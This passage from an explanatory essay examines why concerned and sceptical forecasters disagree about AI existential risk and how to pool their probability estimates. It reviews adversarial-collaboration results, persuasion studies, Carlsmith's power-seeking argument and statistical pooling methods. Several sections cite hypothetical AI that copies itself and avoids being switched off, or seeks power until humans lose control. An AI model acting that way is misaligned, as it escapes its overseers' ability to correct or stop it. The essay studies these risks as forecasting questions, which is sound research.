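| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are now 22.7 points apart. The gap will grow to 30.3 points if evaluators find the abilities and shrink to 19.2 if they don't. The researchers combine the pair's estimates into a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities, which makes the expected gap 21.7 points, about one point less than today. On their logarithmic measure, answering the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

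Most of that small gain comes from the case in which nothing alarming happens and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can consistently allow at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%.

The next table gives the median answers for some of the other questions. The groups' starting medians were 25% and 0.1%.

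| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptical: chance | Sceptical: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
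| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If superforecasters became worried, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. If leading alignment researchers became much calmer, the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change, while the concerned group's would fall to 6%. On balance, answering that question would move the camps further apart. Participants probably treated a change of mind as a sign of good new evidence. This is a reasonable form of deference, but they extended it mainly to people who already agreed with them.

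Faster American economic growth by 2030 and compulsory testing of AI systems, both popular topics, made no difference to the median person in either group. Participants divided unexpectedly over explosive growth of the world economy by 2070. Ten thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that AI useful enough to cause such growth must be dangerously powerful, and others that people must have learned to control it.

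Near-term expectations account for little of the gap, though the researchers admit they may have missed better questions. They also didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, which might change their views much more than any single surprise.

### Similar estimates for the next thousand years

The groups came much closer to agreement when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms from AI or its misuse, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

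| Chance that at least one of these happens | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't have to add up.)

Many of the sceptics expect AI to become dangerous, but later than the concerned group does. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, so the sceptics expected a long period in which very capable AI exists but doesn't dominate. They pointed to important tasks that would still need people, the slow progress of robots, and the possibility that society would choose not to use the technology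 widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

The researchers count this as substantial evidence that long-term expectations explain part of the disagreement. But the groups still disagree widely about extinction. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. Much of the thousand-year agreement comes from adding milder outcomes, some of which the sceptics thought at least as likely as the concerned group did. For example, the sceptics gave a 4% chance that misuse of AI would make most people's lives much worse by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2%. The sceptics also doubted that AI would kill most of humanity, even if some people survived. Their median estimate of the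 chance that it would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, compared with 32% in the concerned group.

### Different ideas of what needs explaining

The last explanation is that the groups' worldviews differ on more than AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for a very long time. Concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. Both groups said that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that people will go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

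A concerned participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, described how estimates of the risk depend on which outcome a person treats as the default. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply their probabilities and get a small chance of extinction. Concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive, multiply those probabilities and get a small chance of survival. Neither calculation is wrong in itself, but if there are five conditions and each has a 70% chance, the first method gives a 17% chance of extinction and the second gives 83%.

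Concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted demonstrations. One reader of the institute's summary pointed out that this is a real difference in worldview only if the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects, and otherwise might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, because past cases will always count against the prediction. The researchers asked only about AI, so their results can't show which reader is right. They present their account of the worldviews as a set of observations, and it is the least tested of their four answers.

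### How much weight the project can bear

Each group had 11 people, so one or two could shift its median noticeably. The participants don't represent AI researchers or superforecasters in general, because the organisers chose them for disagreeing strongly and arguing well. The funder helped to choose one side, which may have given that side capable advocates but also people with similar views. No comparison group forecast for eight weeks without debating, so nobody can separate the effect of the debate from the effect of the news.

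The conditional forecasts were also unstable. Participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median was 37%. When the question came up again and they had an hour to think, it was 17%, below the group's estimate at the start of the project. The concerned participants also said that particular safety policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because officials were paying more attention.

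The debate is now more than three years old. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. Sceptics who asked for demonstrations might answer differently now, and so might concerned participants who overestimated or underestimated how reckless companies and governments would be.

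### A short text and an evening lecture

In a much lighter intervention, Field randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts, each taking less than five minutes. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about misuse of AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

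The participants' answers moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had no more effect than the article. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Some complained that their text merely extrapolated from past progress. Field takes the result as a sign that experts have robust worldviews, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and with groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more. It also tested only whether reading could increase concern, because no one was given a sceptical text.

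A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, co-written by Kestin and Soares, the median estimate among the 89 people who answered both surveys rose from about 50% to about 70%.

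The change in the median overstates how much opinion shifted, because people chose from seven ranges and a few of them crossing a boundary can move the median by 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by 1.3. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer.

| Knowledge of the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
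|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew least changed their views most, as one would expect if only hearing an argument for the first time matters. The fall among experts is based on two people. Everyone in the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they answered right after hearing the speaker, when some may have felt pressure to agree. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. The audience also became more confident on average, after one invited speaker made the case and a moderator raised the objections.

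These studies suggest that exposure to the arguments can shift newcomers' views modestly and well-informed people's views very little. Both effects are far too small to close a 200-fold gap in odds.

### Many readers of one argument

People who have carefully read the same argument can still end up very far apart. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which divides the case for concern into six steps. He estimated the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. He gave a 65% chance that powerful AI capable of pursuing its own plans would be feasible by 2070, and an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build it. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and a 65% chance that some unsafe systems would then seek power in very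 harmful ways. He gave a 40% chance that this would grow until humanity permanently lost control, and a 95% chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, these figures give about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith published reviews in which other people gave their own probabilities. Soares put the total at 77% or more, and the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%. Their odds differ by a factor of more than ten million, although both had written detailed comments on the same document. Most other reviewers gave probabilities much closer to Carlsmith's 5%.

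Moderate disagreements about each step can produce differences like the one between the two camps. A reader who halves all six of Carlsmith's figures gets 0.08%, a little below the sceptical group's final median, while one who moves each figure halfway to 100% gets 29%, a little above the concerned group's. Neither reader has rejected any step outright, and if a debate led them to agree on the midpoint for one step, most of the gap between them would remain.

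### What the remaining disagreement turns on

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of what people say in public, suggests that the camps mostly aren't arguing about values, such as how much a small risk to humanity matters compared with the benefits of AI. The researchers used several language models to break down interviews from Lex Fridman's technology podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. They sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and value judgements, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk.

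The two conclusions were incompatible in 82% of these pairs on existential risk, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about AI and human relationships. On existential risk, the speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims, and rarely about present facts. Values and definitions played a larger part in the arguments about relationships than in the others. For example, people disagreed about whether comfort from an artificial companion is worth having.

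LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast dangerous abilities will arrive and whether people will get a second chance after a failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to keep up with new dangers. For example, he thinks people's own AI assistants will block manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine, because the system's makers would have to avoid every serious error for a hundred years or more.

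The study's podcast guests aren't a sample of experts, and what they say may not be what convinced them. They also left about a third of their causal premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. Still, Koçak and colleagues used a completely different method from the adversarial collaboration and found much the same sources of disagreement, namely how quickly AI becomes dangerous, what goals it will have, and whether people can correct their mistakes in time.

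One possible reason eight weeks of discussion did so little is that the groups started from different assumptions. Under Bayes' rule, such a difference can persist even when both sides respond correctly to the same argument. Suppose one person starts at 20% and another at 0.1%, and both agree that a new argument is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming. The first should move to 43% and the second to 0.3%, but their odds still differ by the same factor as before. Discussion narrows that factor when one person has evidence that the other lacks, or when they come to judge some piece of evidence more alike. The small convergence in 2023 suggests that little of the gap came from evidence that either side could share in conversation.

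The other reading is that people were defending their side. The organisers had sorted them into two labelled teams, and one tournament participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn there too. A reader of the 2023 results argued that safety researchers face more pressure to hold their position, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. However, all the concerned participants who changed their estimates moved toward the sceptics. Trusting mainly one's own group could also reflect an honest belief that the other group reasons badly, rather than loyalty.

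If different starting assumptions explain the gap, a forecaster has to decide which assumptions are reasonable, and can use both groups' arguments without adopting either group's estimate. If loyalty to a group explains it, both estimates deserve less weight. Forecasters have a way to test these explanations, because participants recorded in 2023 what they would believe if certain events happened by 2030. If evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid being switched off, the median sceptic's estimate should rise to about 1%. If they don't, the median concerned participant's should fall to about 23%. Participants who were reasoning from their assumptions should make roughly those changes, while those defending a side will be more likely to find reasons to dismiss the result.

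## Combining estimates that rest on different evidence

A forecaster who thinks either camp's starting assumptions could be right may want to use both groups' median estimates from the end of the 2023 debate, 20% and 0.12%. Well-known formulas for pooling these estimates into one probability give answers from 0.03% to 23%, so choosing a formula matters about as much as choosing a camp.

### Two kinds of average

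The plain average of the two estimates is 10%. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, describes averaging probabilities as the most widely used way to combine them. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, also known as logarithmic pooling. For two people it is the square root of the product of their odds:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173

This is a probability of 1.7%. Averaging the two log-odds gives the same result.

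A forecaster should use the plain average if one of the camps has the right figure and each is equally likely to be the one. The sceptics' exact figure then hardly matters, because even an estimate of zero would leave the average at 10%. The geometric mean is far more sensitive to very low estimates. One sceptic began the debate at 0.0000001%, and the geometric mean of that figure and 20% is 0.0016%, so a single very confident person can almost determine the answer. The two camps' geometric mean of 1.7% is about a sixth of their plain average, and a weighted plain average would match it only if the sceptics had 92% of the weight. The choice of method matters little when estimates are close together. For 1% and 4%, the plain average is 2.5% and the geometric mean is 2.0%.

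The geometric mean handles new evidence better than the plain average. Suppose both camps learn something that is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming. The geometric mean rises to 4.9% whether the forecaster pools the estimates before or after this news. The plain average rises to 25% if the forecaster pools first, but to 22% if the camps update first. In the second case, the forecaster can remove the mismatch by also giving more weight to the concerned camp, which thought such news more likely. Anyone who uses a plain average therefore has to keep revising the weights.

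The result of averaging also depends on the order in which a forecaster considers other people's estimates. A forecaster at 5% who averages their estimate with the concerned camp's, and then averages the result with the sceptics', ends at 6.3%, but they end at 11% if they start with the sceptics. *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) shows that the only standard rule that avoids this problem is one that multiplies people's odds.

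A more serious problem is that neither average can fall outside the range of the estimates it combines. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, give the example of two people who watch a horse race and are each 80% confident that Horse A won. Learning that the other person agrees should make each of them more confident, but both averages stay at 80%.

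Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, explain a proof about a layperson who would fully adopt either expert's opinion on hearing it alone. This person cannot consistently plan to average the experts' opinions unless certain that the experts will never disagree. For a yes-or-no question, the same is true of the geometric mean.

### When each camp has evidence the other lacks

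Suppose both camps began with the same credence and then gathered independent evidence. By Bayes' rule, each camp's present odds are the starting odds times the likelihood ratio of its evidence. Dividing a camp's present odds by the starting odds therefore recovers the strength of its evidence, even if nobody says what the evidence was. Someone who had both sets of evidence should multiply the starting odds by both ratios, which simplifies to

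combined odds = (first camp's odds × second camp's odds) / starting odds

| Shared starting credence | Concerned camp's evidence | Sceptical camp's evidence | Combined credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 250 to 1 for catastrophe | 1.2 to 1 for | 23% |
| 1% | 25 to 1 for | 8 to 1 against | 2.9% |
| 10% | 2.25 to 1 for | 92 to 1 against | 0.27% |

With the camps' present estimates fixed, a higher starting credence leads to a lower combined estimate. If everyone started at 10%, the sceptics must have found very strong evidence to get down to 0.12%, while the concerned camp needed only weak evidence to reach 20%. If everyone started at 0.1%, even the sceptics have moved up slightly, and the combined estimate is higher than either camp's. The combined estimate falls outside the range of the two camps' estimates whenever both have moved in the same direction, which here means a starting credence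 below 0.12% or above 20%.

The simplest form of the rule that Easwaran and colleagues propose just multiplies the odds together. This produces the figure of 0.03%, and it is correct if everyone started at 50%. When people share background knowledge, they recommend also dividing by the starting odds. For example, if three friends in Southern California each give an 80% chance of a sunny Saturday only because it is sunny there 80% of the time, their agreement is no reason to go above 80%.

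The camps can have started from different credences, as long as the forecaster knows what those were. Suppose the concerned camp started at 10% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The concerned camp's evidence then favours catastrophe by 2.25 to 1 and the sceptics' by 1.2 to 1, so a forecaster who starts at 1% should move to 2.7%. In this case both camps' evidence makes catastrophe more likely, and they disagree almost entirely because their starting credences differed. The debate gave some support to this explanation, but the organisers didn't ask participants what they had believed before they first studied AI.

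Multiplying two experts' odds can also overstate what they know. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely, and two experts each watch one toss. Both see heads, so each gives a 67% chance of heads on the next toss. The combined estimate should be 67% if they watched the same toss and 75% if they watched different ones, but multiplying their odds gives 80%. Even with different tosses, multiplying gives too high a number because it assumes the experts' evidence is independent given the result of the next toss, when it is independent only given the coin's bias. The same error could occur with AI risk, since both camps' evidence may depend on a single unknown fact, such as how hard it is to control a trained system's goals.

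Sometimes even multiplying moves the estimate too little. Suppose a catastrophe requires both very capable AI and unsafe goals, and most people give each a 10% chance. One expert learns that very capable AI is certain, and another learns that unsafe goals are certain. Each expert now gives the catastrophe a 10% chance, up from 1%. Averaging their estimates gives 10%, and multiplying their changes in odds gives 55%, but together the experts know that the catastrophe will happen. No formula applied to their overall estimates can recover this, so it's better to ask experts about the parts of the question they know and combine their answers.

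*Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2024) gives three examples that lead to different answers because the experts are related in different ways. The 22 people in the debate had argued for eight weeks and could list each other's main points, so independent evidence is a poor assumption for them. That assumption fits better when a machine-learning researcher and a safety researcher have never read each other's work.

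### Pushing an average outward

Organisers of forecasting tournaments face a milder version of this problem, because their forecasters share only some of their information. A common remedy is extremizing, which means averaging the forecasts and then moving the average toward 0% or 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes extremizing the geometric mean as a state-of-the-art method, and explains that the adjustment should be larger when the experts' information overlaps less.

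The independent-evidence rule makes the largest adjustment to the geometric mean of the camps' odds, doubling its distance from the starting credence on the log-odds scale. That distance should stay the same if the camps' evidence overlaps completely, and be multiplied by a number between 1 and 2 if it overlaps partially.

| Shared starting credence | Complete overlap (× 1) | Partial overlap (× 1.5) | No overlap (× 2) |
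|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 23% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 0.68% | 0.27% |

Whether extremizing should raise or lower an estimate depends on the starting credence. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) defines extremizing as moving an estimate away from 50%. That makes sense for a question such as which of two candidates will win an election. For AI catastrophe, it would lower an estimate of 1.7%, even if everyone had started at 0.1% and raised their estimates because of the evidence.

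Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, measure how much it helps to know the estimate the experts started from. They compare each method with an ideal forecaster who has all the experts' information, and calculate what share of that forecaster's gain in accuracy the method guarantees. With two experts, trusting one at random guarantees 50% of the gain, averaging guarantees 71%, and averaging and then moving the result away from a known starting estimate guarantees 76%. Without knowing the starting estimate, no method can do much better than averaging. All three guarantees assume that each expert's information becomes less useful as others add theirs, and the 71% and 76% guarantees need a stricter version of that assumption. Neither version covers cases like the two discoveries above, where each expert's information is worth much more once the other's is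 known.

According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often requires very little extremizing (moving the average closer to 0 or 1), because the members have talked to each other and each already uses almost everything the team knows. Such teams tend to converge, but the two AI camps didn't.

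### Many opinions from one source

Counting people who all learned from the same source can easily make a weak case look overwhelming. For a study published in November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the main AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%.

If a forecaster at 1% treated each model as an independent expert who had also started at 1%, a single answer of 10% would have a likelihood ratio of 11. Three such answers would raise the forecaster's credence to 93%, and five of the 241 would raise it to 99.9%.

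Models learn largely from human-written text, including published surveys on this question, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The 10% figure also lies between the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2%. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. If all 241 models are repeating the published polls, their answers add no evidence beyond those polls, and a forecaster who has already taken the polls into account should ignore the models' answers.

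Newer models agree with each other more closely than older ones. This could equally be because they are getting closer to the truth or because their training is more similar. Similar training alone doesn't explain so well why the typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, which are usually more capable. But price is only a rough guide to capability, and more capable models might just be more familiar with writing by people worried about AI risk.

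A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the value of a crowd. If the errors of n estimates have an average correlation of r, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of 241 models have a correlation of 0.9, the models provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent ones. By the same arithmetic, eleven worried researchers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide less evidence than two independent researchers.

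Majority voting can make a group less accurate than its average member. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals to judge the market price of twentieth-century artworks. For a piece worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority vote was right only 10% of the time. All the professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so the vote counted that one fact once for each of them. A poll on AI catastrophe may likewise count a shared argument once for every person who holds it, such as "disasters on this scale are very rare" among sceptics or "more intelligent species have displaced others" among people who are worried.

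The double counting that Lewis described also affects multiplied odds. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, someone who is 80% confident meets two people who are each 60% confident on separate evidence, and should rise to 90%. If those two have already combined their views, they will both say 69%, and multiplying again gives 95%. A forecaster can correct for this by raising each person's odds to a power below 1. If five opinions seem to be worth only three independent ones, the power is three fifths.

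### Answers that are more popular than expected

Prelec and colleagues designed a method for finding the right answer when most people have the same misleading information. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes, because they knew only that it is a large and historic city. They expected nearly everyone to agree. The minority who said no mostly expected to be outvoted, presumably because they knew that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people don't know this. As a result, the correct answer, "no", was more popular than predicted.

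To see why this works, suppose 90% of people would say Philadelphia is the capital if it were, and 60% would say so if it weren't. People who know both percentages, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, will predict a figure between the two. If 60% actually say it is, that is less than predicted, so Philadelphia must not be the capital, even though most people said it was.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and was 14% for general knowledge.

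The method doesn't require anyone to know the true answer, so a survey team could apply it to AI catastrophe now. For questions that can't yet be settled, Prelec and colleagues suggest asking what current evidence supports, for example whether a large rise in global temperature is more likely than not given what people know today. An AI version might ask whether current evidence supports a risk of catastrophe above 1% this century. If 60% of researchers said yes but the group had predicted that 40% would, "yes" would be the surprisingly popular answer.

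Several problems limit how far the result can be trusted. All 490 test questions had answers that researchers could check, and none was about the distant future. The method also needs people to have a reasonable idea of how opinion would divide in each possible world, but nobody knows how many researchers would be worried if a catastrophe were coming. The people who knew about Harrisburg knew a fact that settled the question, whereas each AI camp believes it has an insight the other lacks. People may also misjudge what others think for reasons unrelated to AI. A safety researcher whose colleagues are mostly worried may overestimate how common worry is, which would make worry look surprisingly unpopular.

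The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring. For this method, Karger and colleagues propose randomly dividing accurate forecasters into two teams and rewarding each team for predicting the other's median. This encourages careful work on questions that won't resolve for decades, if the rules also prevent collusion and lazy guessing. But it rewards agreement with other good forecasters, so someone who knows a relevant fact that the others don't would earn more by keeping quiet about it. Karger and colleagues recommend treating the scores cautiously, as imperfect substitutes for accuracy, until they are shown to reduce noise or bias or to predict observable events.

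### Reporting the evidence for and against separately

A single probability does not show how much evidence it rests on. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends also reporting two other numbers, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

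Lohn gives the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Since two sides are blank, at most four could have stars, so the plausibility is 4/6. Someone asked for a probability might reasonably say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 exists because the other three sides are hidden.

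For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% between certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The two camps could then agree on the evidence for catastrophe but give very different probabilities because they disagree about how much anyone knows. The sceptics might assign 0.05% to certainty of catastrophe, 49.95% to certainty of no catastrophe and 50% to ignorance, while the concerned camp might assign 0.05%, 0.15% and 99.8%. If each camp leaves out ignorance and rescales the other two figures to total 100%, the sceptics' probability of catastrophe is 0.1% and the concerned camp's is 25%, which were their medians at the start of the debate.

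Lohn also explains how to combine experts' estimates. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain there won't be one, while another is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain there won't be one. Multiplying their figures gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts conflict as ignorance, which gives catastrophe a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71, which gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility.

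Multiplying the experts' odds gives the same 4.2% if both started at 50%. If they had started at 1% and gathered independent evidence, the answer would be 81%. Using Dempster's rule therefore amounts to choosing a starting point of 50%, so it doesn't avoid the need to choose one.

Applied to 20% and 0.12%, Yager's rule gives the following results.

| What the rest of each camp's 100% represents | Belief | Plausibility |
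|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.02% | 20% |
| Ignorance | 20% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but with each camp counted as only 30% reliable | 4.2% | 55% |

The combined estimate depends almost entirely on how the forecaster interprets the experts' numbers. Treating the remaining probability as ignorance makes little sense for the sceptics, who think they have good evidence that there won't be a catastrophe. The 55% in the last row mostly reflects the choice of 30%, which Lohn uses only as an illustration.

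Lohn admits that the various rules can give strange and conflicting results, that experts have less practice with these measures than with probabilities, and that the aim is to communicate risk better as well as to measure it. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. These two questions are more useful than the arithmetic. A sceptic who thinks the evidence is weak on both sides would be saying something very different from one who thinks the evidence for a catastrophe is weak and the evidence against it is strong, even if both put the risk at 0.12%.

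### Keeping two scenarios apart

A forecaster can also keep the estimates separate and say that the risk is about 20% if the concerned camp understands AI correctly and about 0.12% if the sceptics do. This is more informative than a merged figure of 10%, which almost nobody in either group would defend. It also makes clear which decisions depend on who is right. A precaution worth taking at 0.12% is justified whichever camp is right, whereas the case for one worth taking at 10% but not at 2% depends heavily on how much weight each camp gets.

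Keeping the scenarios apart, rather than recording only their average, also lets a forecaster work out how to update the overall risk after new events. Blake and Yael, the sceptical and concerned participants in the earlier example, put the risk at 0.20% and 22.9%, which average 11.6%. They gave a 15% and a 31.5% chance that, by the end of 2030, evaluators would find AI able to copy itself and avoid being switched off. If evaluators do find this, a forecaster who had trusted the two equally should now give Yael 68% of the weight, because she thought it about twice as likely. The overall risk then becomes 21%, based on the revised estimates Blake and Yael said they would have in that case. If evaluators don't find it, Yael's weight falls to 45% and the overall risk to 8.8%.

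The scenarios still need weights. Anyone who divides a budget between AI safety and other causes implicitly assigns them weights, so it is better to choose those weights deliberately.

### One forecaster's calculation

A forecaster might put the risk at 1% before hearing from either group, and assume that other people's first impressions also centre on 1%. Each group's estimate needs three corrections before it can count as evidence.

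**Selection.** With the earlier figures for self-selection, a group drawn from the most worried tenth of people would estimate about 3.6% even if it learned nothing that favoured either answer, and a group drawn from the least worried tenth would estimate about 0.27%. The forecaster should therefore compare the concerned group's 20% with 3.6%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6.6, and the sceptics' 0.12% with 0.27%, which gives 0.44. Easwaran and colleagues treat an over-optimistic basketball fan the same way. If the fan would give the home team a 60% chance without any particular evidence, only the difference between the fan's estimate and 60% is informative.

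Since the concerned group had no reading list on the sceptics' case, the forecaster counts 80% of the sceptics' evidence but 60% of the concerned group's, measured on the log-odds scale. Both percentages are guesses. Applying them means raising the sceptics' ratio to the power 0.8, which gives 0.52, and the concerned group's to the power 0.6, which gives 3.1.

After eight weeks of argument, the groups' evidence is no longer independent. The forecaster therefore raises each ratio to the power of ¾, halfway between 1, which would be right if the evidence did not overlap, and ½, which would be right if it overlapped completely. The ratios become 0.61 and 2.3.

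The combined odds are 0.0101 × 0.61 × 2.3 = 0.014, or a credence of 1.4%. After the discounts, the two groups' estimates of 20% and 0.12% move the forecaster's credence by less than half a percentage point. The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in one row, which changes two.

| Assumption | Change | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's own starting credence | 0.1% or 10% | 0.14% or 14% |
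| Centre of other people's first impressions | 0.1% or 10% | 14% or 0.12% |
| Both of these together | 0.1% or 10% | 1.6% or 1.3% |
| Selection | Correct only the concerned group or only the sceptics | 0.66% or 2.6% |
| Engagement | Ignore the concerned group or the sceptics | 0.62% or 2.3% |
| Overlap | Complete or none | 1.3% or 1.6% |

Correcting both groups equally for selection makes little difference here, since the answer would be 1.2% with no correction. It would matter much more with a plain average, which the same correction lowers from 10% to 3.4%. Correcting only one group is a serious mistake under either method.

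The answer depends most on how the forecaster's starting credence compares with other people's. If the forecaster knows nothing about AI beyond what goes into ordinary first impressions, the two should be equal, and the answer stays close to 1.4% whatever their shared value. It can be far from 1.4% only if the forecaster has good reasons of their own for starting higher or lower than other people.

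Those reasons can easily overlap with the camps' evidence too. Suppose the forecaster reached 10% by reading the concerned group's arguments. That group's opinion should then get zero weight, because including it would count the same arguments twice. This lowers the credence from 14% to 6.4%.
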